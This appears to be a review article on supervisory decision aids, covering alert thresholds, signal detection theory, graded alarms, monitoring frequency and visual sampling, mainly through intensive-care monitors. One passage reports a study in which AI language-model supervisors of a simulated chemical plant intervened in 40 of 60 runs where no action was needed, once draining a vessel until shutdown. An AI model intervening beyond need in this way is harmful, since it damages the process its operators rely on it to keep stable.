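# Adjustable alerts, monitoring frequency and explanations in supervisory decision aids

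## Supervisory decision aids and the settings their operators can change

Supervisory control is work in which a person oversees an automated process and steps in when necessary. The term comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general instructions and gets summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe the work as a cycle. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes if the automatic control falls short, and learns from the outcome to plan better. The supervisor makes the small adjustments continually, but the learning can take much longer to influence plans.

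Most supervisors have help with monitoring. A decision aid is a system that alerts, advises or recommends while a person keeps the final decision, and an intensive-care nurse works with one for most of a shift. Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024) spent 102 hours observing a ward for up to 21 patients in a German university hospital for *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*. Sensors on each patient send heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and other measurements to a bedside monitor, which sounds an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. Screens outside the rooms show several patients at once, and a nurse busy at one bed can call up another patient's figures on the monitor there. The nurse is a supervisor in the looser sense that Sheridan and Hennessy allow, where a computer condenses raw data into a display and a person acts on it, because a patient is not an automated process.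 An operator in a power plant's control room is in a similar position, as is a person overseeing a software agent, an AI program that carries out a task over many steps and may ask permission before some of them.

### Four settings

The alert threshold is the strength of evidence at which the aid issues an alert. On a bedside monitor, it appears as a few numbers in a menu. A Philips configuration manual for one family of monitors shows an oxygen-saturation menu with a high limit of 100, a low limit of 90, a further limit of 80 for severe drops, and a 10-second delay on the low alarm. If the nurse lowers the low limit from 90 to 88, this *raises* the alert threshold, because saturation must fall further, which is stronger evidence of trouble, before the monitor alerts. Small changes can have large effects. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*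 found 62% fewer oxygen alarms with a limit of 88% and a 25-second delay than with a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay.

Aids built on machine learning have the same setting in other forms. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested a program that looks for brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. It computes a confidence score for each moment and flags those above a cut-off. The researchers chose a cut-off that favours catching events, reasoning that clinicians can discard the false ones. Penda, the healthcare provider in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), set its threshold in words. It added explanations and examples to a language model's instructions to define which gaps in a patient's care deserve a red alert rather than a yellow or green one.

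Monitoring frequency can mean how often the aid checks or reports, or how often the operator looks. A nurse can set a monitor's blood-pressure cuff to measure automatically at a chosen interval. A longer interval disturbs the patient less but gives pressure more time to fall unnoticed. How often the nurse glances at the overview screen is a habit rather than a setting, and it depends partly on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators who distrust a system may spend much of their time checking its low-level functions, while operators whose system has always done well may act too seldom.

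The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much control the person keeps. The operator changes it with a mode selector or a list of permissions. Mosch and colleagues asked ward staff about a planned program that would detect when a patient's alarm limits no longer fit and suggest better ones. A hospital could have the nurse enter any new limit by hand, let the program apply it once the nurse agrees, or let the program change limits unasked and report afterwards. The last option saves work but removes a check. For a software agent, the equivalent may be a list of actions that require an approval prompt, which asks the operator for permission before the agent acts.

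The operator changes the level or settings of adaptable automation, whereas adaptive automation changes its own. For example, an alarm for newborns that adjusted its own limits as the baby gained weight would be adaptive.

An explanation display is the part of the interface that shows the aid's goals, reasons, confidence or predictions. Human-factors papers call the property transparency, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as the understandability and predictability of a system. The operator opens a panel or picks a level of detail, which leaves the alerts unchanged but gives the operator more information for judging them. In the sleep study, one version of the program gave only its flags, while the other also showed the confidence score, the cut-off, and the stretches of signal that had weighed most in the decision, from up to ten recording channels in the minute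 around the event. The extra information takes time to read, and scoring was slower with it. Letting the operator choose the amount of explanation is called adaptable transparency. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended something similar in 1984, with one display mode close to the details of the task and another that summarises them.

### What an alert can get right and wrong

An aid that either alerts or stays silent has four possible outcomes. If a real event occurs, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If no event occurs, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

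In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues explain signal detection theory, the standard model of how these outcomes arise. The theory represents readings from real events and readings from non-events as two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. (Many papers call it sensitivity, which in medicine means the hit rate.) The threshold is a cut-off on the scale of readings. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error. Discriminability usually depends on the technology, and users can do little about it, but they can move the threshold in a few seconds.

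The table uses a hypothetical monitor with a d′ of 2 that takes 1,000 readings, 50 of them from patients in real trouble. The lower threshold is halfway between the peaks for non-events and real events, and the higher one is at the peak for real events.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 42 | 25 |
| Misses | 8 | 25 |
| False alarms | 151 | 22 |
| Correct rejections | 799 | 928 |
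| Chance that an alert is true | 22% | 53% |
| Chance that silence is correct | 99% | 97% |

The last two rows are the positive and negative predictive values. Unlike d′, they depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event is present:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate in the table is 5%. If the same monitor is used at its lower threshold in a ward where the base rate is 1%, only about one alert in twenty is true. An aid that performs well in a test with many real events can therefore be a nuisance where real events are rare.

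In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer used the term compliance for acting when an aid alerts and reliance for refraining from action when it is silent. The distinction is useful because, as Botzer and colleagues show, the reason to comply depends on the positive predictive value and the reason to rely depends on the negative predictive value, for a person who wants the best expected result. Raising the threshold in the table increases the positive predictive value and lowers the negative one, so the nurse has more reason to answer alarms and slightly less reason to trust silence.

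Staff on the German ward showed both responses, but the two did not vary together. Staff immediately paused or ignored most alarms that weren't red. Yet they relied on the alarms to alert them when a patient was getting worse, and one physician worried that less responsive limits would delay the warning until "the catastrophe is there".

### Why designers offer control, and why they hesitate

The simplest argument for adjustable settings is that no single setting suits every case. Young children's hearts beat faster than older children's, so a single heart-rate limit across a paediatric ward produces needless alarms for some patients. The best setting can also depend on the task. Botzer and colleagues give the example of a cook making a stir-fry, who might want a less responsive smoke alarm for the next half hour. Users also often know things the designer could not. Nurses in *Coping strategies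 of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* typically began with the standard limits, then widened them for stable patients and adjusted them carefully for the critically ill.

Users also differ in skill, but it is harder to say how the alert threshold should reflect this. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a collision alarm for cars. Novice drivers miss signs of danger, which is a reason to give them an alarm that goes off readily. But they may also brake hard at false alarms that an expert would ignore, which is a reason to make the alarm less responsive. Only a test with that alarm and those drivers can show which effect is larger. In Gadala and colleagues' spell-checking experiment, the better threshold depended on the combination of the user's ability and the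 difficulty of the text. On easy passages, the abler editors made 30% fewer errors with the more responsive setting.

People also like having control. Botzer and colleagues recount a forecasting study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes in which users were more satisfied when they could alter the display and choose the forecasting model. Their forecasts were no better overall, because some chose inferior models. But those who chose an accurate model did better than people who were given the same model without a choice. So control may be valuable in itself, provided the user can tell a good setting from a bad one.

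Users often can't find the correct setting. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two obstacles: the correct setting is hard to work out, especially since people react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed for the calculation is hard to collect. In the invented example above, raising the monitor's threshold spares the nurse 129 false alarms but adds 17 misses. Anyone on the ward would notice the drop in false alarms within a shift, but they might not notice the misses, which make no sound. Gadala and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to prefer the threshold that had served them better than the one that had served them worse.

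Adjusting settings also takes time from other work. On the German ward, staff were supposed to review alarm limits every morning but often had no time. Physicians and nurses agreed on changes at the bedside but did not always enter them in the patient's record, so the next shift could start with the wrong limits and have to search for the doctor responsible.

Adjustable thresholds let an organisation pass responsibility for some failures to its users, "for better or for worse", as Gadala and colleagues put it. Some manufacturers sell adjustable tools with no guidance on how to choose a setting, so a nurse using one carries the blame for a bad setting when nobody equipped them to choose well. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about human oversight of AI, which can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the agency to do so.

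Designers can give operators partial control. On the Philips monitors, staff can change settings while monitoring a patient, but only people with the hospital's authorisation and a password can store a change permanently. Penda kept control over what counted as a red alert.

### Where the evidence comes from

Different kinds of evidence about these settings help answer different questions. Researchers can use theory to calculate the best setting from assumptions about how well the aid distinguishes events from non-events, how common the events are and how serious each type of error is. Theory cannot show whether a tired nurse would choose that setting.

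Laboratory experiments can show what people do with a setting and isolate the cause, at low cost. Gadala and colleagues chose to study spell-checking for these reasons, using 47 participants and text with planted errors. They argue that radiologists use similar mental processes when they read X-rays with a computer's prompts, but insist that the size and direction of any effect need to be measured again for each aid.

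Simulators resemble the real job more closely. Researchers can use them to stage and repeat an emergency that a real plant might not see in decades. Sheridan and Hennessy note that a rare event is no longer rare once a simulator produces it on demand, so operators may behave differently. The operators' actions also change the course of events, so no two runs are quite alike.

Records of use show which settings people actually had and when they changed them, but usually not why. Researchers can also use stored data to count the alarms that a different limit would have produced, as the pulse-oximeter analysis did. This count does not show how nurses would have responded to the remaining alarms.

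In surveys and interviews, people give reasons for what they do, but they don't report their own routines reliably. Mosch and colleagues asked staff to draw a chart of everything they think about during a shift, and nobody included monitoring. When asked where monitoring came in, the same staff connected it to most of the tasks they had drawn.

Accident reports describe real operators in high-stakes situations, often in great detail, but they are slow to analyse and depend on memory. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study of nuclear plant failures in which reconstructing the operators' decisions took nearly 120 hours per event, even with reasonably complete reports, and the investigators had only four major events to study. Accident reports also cover cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often the same setting did no harm.

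## Where an alert threshold should be set when a person makes the decision

Moving an alert threshold trades misses against false alarms, so the best setting depends on how often real events occur and how serious each kind of error is. Signal detection theory combines these into a formula for cases where the alert is itself the decision. In supervisory work, a person hears the alert, may look for other evidence, and then decides whether to act, which can change where the threshold should be set.

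### The formula

At a given reading, the likelihood ratio, β, is the height of the bell curve for events divided by the height of the curve for non-events. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. On its curves, a pressure of 30 is about twice as likely in a diseased eye as in a healthy one, so β is about 2. At a pressure of 20, β is one half.

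To find the best cut-off, imagine lowering it by a tiny step, so that the aid alerts on a few more readings. Some of these come from real events, and each turns a miss into a hit. The rest come from non-events, and each turns a correct rejection into a false alarm. The number of new hits is proportional to the base rate times the height of the event curve at the cut-off. The number of new false alarms is proportional to (1 − base rate) times the height of the non-event curve. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as the new hits gain more than the new false alarms lose. At the best cut-off the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

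β* = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

The aid should alert whenever a reading's β is above β*. Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same reasoning to judge animals' choices and describes the rule geometrically. The best cut-off is where the curves cross after each is scaled by how common its category is and how often a correct response earns a reward.

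Rare events raise β*, and costly misses lower it. If the two curves are equally wide, the position of the cut-off, in standard deviations above the peak for non-events, is

cut-off = (natural logarithm of β* ÷ d′) + (d′ ÷ 2)

### A worked example

The hypothetical monitor introduced earlier has a d′ of 2 and takes 1,000 readings, 50 of them from patients in real trouble. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0 for a correct outcome, then β* is (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (1 ÷ 10), or 1.9, and the cut-off is 1.32. At that cut-off, the monitor catches 75% of events and gives a false alarm on 9.3% of non-events. This produces about 38 hits, 12 misses and 89 false alarms, for a total penalty of about 213.

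The earlier formula for the positive predictive value, an application of Bayes' theorem, gives 30%. The matching formula for silence is

negative predictive value = [(1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)] ÷ [(1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate) + (1 − hit rate) × base rate]

which comes to 98.6%. Even at the best possible setting, then, seven alerts in ten are false. This looks like a fault, but it follows from the costs. A reading exactly at the cut-off has a 1 in 11 chance of being a real event. Eleven such readings would produce ten false alarms, costing 10 in all, and one hit, which saves 10, so alerting on them just breaks even. Readings further above the cut-off are more likely to be real, which brings the average up to 30%.

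By the same reasoning, an aid that outputs a probability should alert when that probability is above the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but also flags 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. By this rule, 5% is right if a missed cancer is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 2% is right if it is 49 times as harmful.

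The table compares the best threshold with other ways of choosing one for the monitor.

| How the threshold is chosen | Cut-off | Hits | False alarms | Alerts that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the costs, ignoring the base rate | −0.15 | 49 | 532 | 8% | 540 |
| For the lowest total cost | 1.32 | 38 | 89 | 30% | 213 |
| For the fewest errors | 2.47 | 16 | 6 | 71% | 347 |
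| So that 80% of alerts are true | 2.75 | 11 | 3 | 80% | 390 |
| Monitor switched off | none | 0 | 0 | – | 500 |

A designer who considers only how bad a miss is, and ignores how rare events are, will set a threshold that does worse than having no monitor. Minimising the number of errors also works badly, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that requires 80% of alerts to be true gives up 27 of the 38 hits to avoid 86 false alarms, which would be the best setting only if a false alarm were about 1.7 times as bad as a miss.

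When the base rate is very low, there are far more false alarms for each real event. Swets and colleagues report an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags, giving 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

Swets (1992) complained in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of fitting the threshold to the situation. Cockpit warnings were still an example in 2000, when Swets and colleagues found that buyers commonly specified a high hit rate and said nothing about false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply.

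### When a person answers the alert

Suppose a nurse hears the monitor's alerts but has no other evidence. Under the expected-value rule that Botzer and colleagues use, and with the costs above, the nurse should act whenever the chance of trouble is more than 1 in 11. That chance is 30% after an alert and 1.4% without one. The nurse should therefore answer every alert (full compliance), even though most are false, and leave the patient alone when there is no alert (full reliance).

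Usually the nurse does have other evidence, such as the patient's colour or breathing. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, treat the aid and the person as two detectors and work out how the person should combine them. The person needs two cut-offs for their own evidence, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after silence:

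β* after an alert = β* without the aid × (aid's false-alarm rate ÷ aid's hit rate)

β* after silence = β* without the aid × [(1 − aid's false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − aid's hit rate)]

For the monitor at its best threshold, these values are 0.24 and 6.9. After an alert, the nurse should act unless what they see at the bedside is over four times as likely in a patient who is fine as in one who is in trouble. Without an alert, they should act only if what they see is at least about seven times as likely in a patient in trouble.

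The best threshold for the monitor hardly changes for a nurse who does this perfectly. If the nurse's own d′ is 1 and their evidence is independent of the monitor's, the total cost falls from 213 to about 204 without any change to the threshold. Adjusting the threshold as well lowers the cost by less than 1 more. Most reasons to set it elsewhere come from the ways real people differ from this ideal nurse.

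When a person makes the decision, the alert threshold should reflect that person's limited time. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automated monitor watching the same process through partly correlated channels. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the best hit and false-alarm rates for the automated monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting was not the best for the operator and monitor together, and that designers could improve their combined performance a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

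For example, say the nurse can answer only 47 alerts in 1,000 readings and can't tell which are true. At the threshold of 1.32, the monitor gives 126 alerts, and a nurse who answers 47 of them at random reaches 14 patients in real trouble. At a threshold of 2, the higher setting in the earlier example, the monitor performs worse on its own but gives only 47 alerts, so the nurse can answer them all and reach 25 patients in real trouble.

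People also ignore alerts that they have time to answer. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants doing a quality-control task with an alarm system alongside other tasks. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check whether an alarm was true, and half or fewer of the alarms were, most adopted a strategy that left many alarms unanswered. One such strategy, well known from earlier studies, is probability matching, in which people who find that 30% of alarms are true answer about 30% of them. This is a poor strategy because the alarms they skip are as likely to be true as the ones they answer.

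If the nurse in the example matched probabilities, they would act on only 11 of the monitor's 38 hits, and the total cost would rise from 213 to about 414. Raising the threshold to 2 would reduce it to about 378, because the nurse would answer a larger share of the alerts. Giving the nurse a way to check alerts may help more. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data. The benefit remained when checking took more work, although workload from other tasks did affect it. A low threshold is therefore easier to justify when the operator has the time and means to check alerts.

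False alarms can also make people trust the absence of an alarm less. In theory, this trust should depend only on the negative predictive value, which is how often the absence of an alarm is correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who looked for a digit in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue meant the digit was likely to be there, and a green cue meant it was not. Two groups were compared to measure the effect of false alarms, and the green cue was right 90% of the time in both. Participants relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but did not use it at all when the red cue was right only 75% of the time. More misses did not reduce compliance with the red cue.

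One proposed explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues doubted this, at least in its simple form, because every trial had a visible cue and participants learned at once whether they had been right. They suggested that people may be more afraid of missing something, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting the system when it gives no alert.

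A later experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, fits this suggestion. In it, 72 students could look at an image again for a small penalty. When the task was described as cancer screening, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often looked at an image again whether or not the aid had flagged it. They did this much less when the same task was described as sorting tissue. On a ward, a low threshold may therefore take up more staff time than the false alarms alone, because staff may also start checking patients whose monitors are silent.

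False alarms can also draw attention away from real events. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study by Zheng and colleagues in which more false prompts from a computer led readers to miss more possible cancers in areas without prompts. A calculation based only on the computer's hits and false alarms would leave out these misses.

### Alerts with more than one level

An aid that can only alert or stay silent discards information, because a reading just above the threshold produces the same alert as one far above it. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the effect when an aid and a person each have a d′ of 1 and use independent evidence. Together they could reach a d′ of about 1.4 if the person could use the aid's full reading, but at most about 1.3 if the person gets only an alert or silence.

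A likelihood alarm keeps some of this information by using several cut-offs and telling the operator how likely each alert is to be true. The name comes from *Likelihood alarm displays*, a 1988 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. Suppose the monitor in the example gives an amber alert above 1.32 and a red one above 2.75:

| Signal | Number in 1,000 readings | Real events among them | Chance of a real event |
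|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 11 | 80% |
| Amber | 112 | 26 | 23% |
| Silence | 874 | 12 | 1.4% |

Graded alerts notify the nurse of about as many real events as the best single threshold does, and also show which 14 alerts most need a fast response. A nurse who can answer only 47 alerts can take all the red ones and a third of the amber ones, reaching about 19 patients in trouble, compared with 14 when all the alerts sound the same. A single threshold of 2 would let this nurse reach 25, so graded alerts still need good cut-offs.

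Each alert level is most useful when it calls for a different action. Swets and colleagues point out that graded responses need a threshold for each step. Amber might mean checking the patient on the next round, and red might mean visiting immediately. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) applies this to business processes. In its framework, one type of alarm could prompt an employee to phone a customer and another could prompt them to email a discount, each with its own costs.

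The levels have to match the real probabilities, which change with the base rate. On a ward where only 1% of readings come from patients in trouble, the same red alert would be true 43% of the time instead of 80%. A nurse who had learned to trust red on the first ward would trust it too much on the second. Poor confidence information may be worse than none. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested confidence displays for sorting security alerts, and participants did worse with a misaligned display than with the baseline display. The paper attributes this mainly to overconfidence and misuse of thresholds.

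### Why users struggle to find the right setting

Meyer and Sheridan name two obstacles: users react strongly to false alarms, and the necessary information is difficult to collect. The worked example shows how serious these obstacles are.

At the best setting, the nurse hears 89 false alarms in 1,000 readings, and 12 events trigger no alarm. A nurse who treats every error as equally bad would naturally raise the threshold to minimize the number of errors. This reduces errors from 101 to about 40 and makes the ward much quieter. The change looks like a success by any measure the nurse can easily observe, but when errors are weighted by seriousness, their total rises from 213 to 347.

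Even someone who understood the consequences of each kind of error would have trouble collecting enough evidence to compare thresholds. Suppose the nurse tries the best threshold for 100 readings and a threshold of 2 for another 100. Each trial contains about five real events, so the nurse should expect one or two misses in the first trial and two or three in the second. But with so few events, the threshold of 2 will produce no more misses than the best threshold in about three out of ten comparisons. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, with about nine in the first trial and two in the second.

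Standard sample-size formulas show how long a reliable comparison would take. Suppose the nurse wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of finding one when none exists.

| Comparison | Readings needed at each setting |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rates at thresholds of 1.32 and 2 | about 180 |
| Miss rates at thresholds of 1.32 and 2 | about 1,100 |
| Miss rates at thresholds of 1 and 1.32 | about 6,300 |

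So the benefit of a higher threshold becomes clear about six times as fast as the harm. If the nurse adjusts the setting after a few hundred readings, they will have good evidence about false alarms but poor evidence about misses.

Even this assumes the nurse finds out about every miss. A patient may recover without anyone noticing the problem, or get worse hours later for reasons nobody connects to the monitor. True alerts are hard to count as well. If the nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or the nurse may have prevented the harm. Swets and colleagues warn that a system's output should not help determine the truth it is scored against, but on a ward, staff often use the alerts to choose which patients to examine more closely.

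More feedback might help, but Gadala and colleagues note that no study had conclusively shown it to improve users' choices of threshold.

### When an operator could know better

Meyer and Sheridan's argument is strongest when the user can rely only on experience with the aid. Operators often have other knowledge, some of it about quantities in the formula that a designer can only estimate.

The base rate is the clearest case. The nurse can know that a patient is at higher risk without any record of past alerts. Suppose the nurse knows that a patient has just had major surgery and that the chance of trouble at each reading is 20% rather than 5%. Then β* falls from 1.9 to 0.4, and the best cut-off moves from 1.32 to 0.54. Over 1,000 such readings, moving the cut-off reduces the total loss from about 572 to 380.

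People also don't need to find the exact setting. Lowering the threshold only to 1.0 would reduce the cost to about 444, which achieves two thirds of the possible saving with less than half the adjustment. People tend to adjust thresholds too little, but here that would still be better than not adjusting them at all. Moving the threshold in the wrong direction is much more harmful than moving it too little.

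An operator may also know better how much harm each kind of error would do. A cook about to make a stir-fry knows that a smoke alarm in the next half hour will probably be false, and that someone is at the stove to notice a real fire. But the person who adjusts the threshold may not be the one who bears the consequences of errors. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the whole system gain and lose by the same outcomes. On a ward, staff bear most of the burden of false alarms, while patients bear most of the harm from misses. In aviation, the burden can fall on other people. Swets and colleagues describe how one aircraft circling an airport after a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for several hours.

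The designer's default threshold may also be wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer observe that designers usually try to minimise misses, so most aids are prone to false alarms. A manufacturer may fear blame for one missed emergency more than for thousands of needless alarms. If so, the default is lower than the formula's result, and an operator who raises it may be correcting an error. Disliking false alarms would then lead the operator to adjust the threshold in the right direction, but they would have no indication of when to stop.

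Knowledge that applies to only one alert is better used to judge that alert than to change the threshold. Swets and colleagues retell an old story about a statistical rule that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the forecast but has no reason to change the rule for everyone else. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a sensor has slipped off a finger should dismiss that alarm and fix the sensor. Raising the alert threshold would also silence later true alarms.

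Whether such corrections help depends on the field. Local weather forecasters treat a computer model's predictions as "guidance, not gospel" and consistently improve on them. For one leading statistical tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients, the developers first thought that clinicians' adjustments might help but later concluded that the adjustments did harm. Feedback may explain the difference. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, whereas a clinician may wait years for the outcome of a violence prediction. Most operators who set alert thresholds are probably more like the clinicians, because they rarely hear about misses.

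An organisation with good records can know more than the designer or the individual operator. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues used logs of past cases to find the alarm threshold with the lowest cost. One of their examples is the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, where customers sometimes keep receiving money after finding work. The calculation includes the costs of investigating and of bothering a customer who did nothing wrong, as well as how much money the agency could still save at each point. They warn that a fixed rule, such as an alarm at a probability of 90%, can be far from the best.

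Their tests on real logs also showed lower costs when the threshold changed as a case went on, and when the alarm sounded after a short delay rather than as soon as the probability crossed the threshold. A hospital could similarly use its stored readings to choose starting limits for each type of patient, and let nurses adjust them based on what they know about each patient. It would still have to test those limits with its own staff.

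## How often to check and how often to be told

An aid can apply an alert threshold only to the readings it takes. It cannot detect a change until the next reading, and more time can pass before anyone sees that reading.

### Three frequencies

The delay before an operator notices a change depends on how often the aid samples the patient or process, how often it reports, and how often the operator looks. Suppose a blood-pressure cuff measures every 5 minutes, the monitor updates a summary screen every hour, and the nurse looks at that screen every 20 minutes. A change that sets off no alert goes unseen, on average, for half of each interval, or about 42 minutes in total. Measuring every minute would save only 2 of those minutes, while updating the screen every half hour would save 15. An operator who wants to hear sooner has to know which interval adds the most delay.

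Faster sampling also causes more false alarms if the threshold stays the same. At its best threshold, the hypothetical monitor from the earlier examples gives a false alarm on 9.3% of readings from patients who are fine. Taking a reading every five minutes produces about one false alarm an hour for each such patient, and taking one every minute produces between five and six if the errors in successive readings are independent.

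*Monitorology* (Malek, 2019) describes experiments on detecting malicious software with intervals of 2 to 16 seconds between samples. Longer intervals made detection only slightly worse, provided the researchers adjusted the alarm threshold. An operator who changes the sampling interval should therefore expect to revisit the threshold as well.

### Timed checks and triggered alerts

An aid can check the process on a timer or wait for an event. Choosing the timer's interval requires a good understanding of how fast the process changes. Event-triggered monitoring can be more efficient, especially in a stable system, because the aid reports only when something changes.

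The drawback is that the user can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened, that the aid missed something, or that the aid has stopped working. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, addressed this problem in a program that watches a team of robots and alerts the person in charge. The program raises a "no-status" alert if a robot stops reporting its position and speed. They also point out that a report that everything is going to plan can be valuable, because it supports the decision to carry on. Such reports matter most when the situation is uncertain or an opponent is active.

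Many systems combine a timer with triggers. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested one on a simulated chemical plant, with an AI language model as the supervisor. Ordinary controllers kept flows, pressures and temperatures near their targets, and the model could change those targets, switch on extra control loops or start prepared procedures. The model made a decision whenever a new alarm went off and at a routine check every two hours. The alarm prompted a fast response to sudden trouble, and the routine check gave the model a chance to detect a slow drift that had not yet crossed an alarm limit.

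Alhazmi also required the model's decisions to be at least 15 minutes apart and capped them at 12 per 48-hour run. The 15-minute gap stops a burst of alarms from causing a burst of adjustments, but an alarm that starts just after a decision may have to wait. Routine checks alone would reach the cap in 24 hours, and the main model made 468 decisions in 39 runs, which is exactly 12 per run. By this arithmetic, the ordinary controllers managed the plant alone for the second half of a run. A limit per shift or per day would avoid that.

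Some limit on checking makes sense because each check is also an opportunity to interfere. In 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing, four versions of the AI supervisor intervened in 40. In one run, the model made five adjustments in under six hours, causing an oscillation that drained a vessel until the plant shut down.

The designer fixed all these timings in advance. An aid can also change its own interval, for example by sampling more often when the system seems to be in danger. This is a form of adaptive automation. *Adaptive Monitoring* (Zavala, Franch and Marco, 2018) found 110 studies of monitoring systems that adjust how they gather data.

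### How often people look

The best-known theory of how often an operator should look at an instrument comes from the psychologist John Senders, who applied a theorem from communications engineering. The theorem states that a signal can be reconstructed from samples taken at a rate of at least 2W, where W is the signal's bandwidth, the highest frequency at which it fluctuates. A pointer with a bandwidth of half a cycle per second would therefore need one look per second.

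*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts Senders's experiments from the 1960s. In the first, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second at each dial closely followed 0.05 + 2.44W, where W is the bandwidth of the dial's signal in hertz. This is near the theoretical rate of 2W. In later experiments, five other students watched six dials, and their looks followed 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at slow dials more often than the theoretical rate and at fast dials much less often.

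The total demand cannot explain this difference, because the bandwidths in both sets of dials add up to 1.2 cycles per second, which requires 2.4 looks per second. Senders suggested that people forget the state of a slow dial and look again to refresh their memory, which leaves fewer looks for the fast ones. The later set included two very slow dials. Another proposal is that people read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the required rate to W. That might explain a line shallower than 2W, but not why the two experiments differed.

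Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its limit. The results closely matched those of Senders, with a slope of 0.61W in the first video and 0.68W in the last. Practice helped a little, but the position of the dials mattered more:

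| Dial | Looks per second under the 2W rule | Fast dials in the middle | Fast dials at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest (0.03 cycles per second) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Fastest (0.48 cycles per second) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Moving the fast dials to the outside of the display made students look at them less, although the signals' bandwidths stayed the same. A designer can therefore change how often operators look at something just by moving it.

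In both layouts, students looked at the slowest dial at least twice as often as the 2W rule required, yet they responded correctly to only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 47% for each of the other dials. A correct response had to come within half a second of the crossing, so someone who looks at a dial every five seconds may know roughly where its pointer is and still miss the crossing. The 2W rule is about following a signal, which is a different task from catching a brief event.

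People also don't check at regular intervals. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* uses computer simulations to illustrate the three models in Senders's thesis. In one of them, conditional sampling, the state of a dial affects how soon a person looks again. Senders could not test this model because the equipment of the time did not record eye movements and pointer positions together. Eisma and colleagues tested it and found that students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast-moving pointers also attracted attention, whether they were approaching the limit or moving away from it.

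*Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), another replication, concluded that both bandwidth and salience (how strongly something stands out) determine where people look, and recommended making critical parts of a display stand out. Operators' looking habits already respond to the state of the process, so a reminder to look every ten minutes could do harm if it replaced those habits instead of adding to them.

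### Weighing a look against its cost

Senders's rule leaves out the burden of each look and the consequences of missing something. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) includes both. It gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the greatest payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available.

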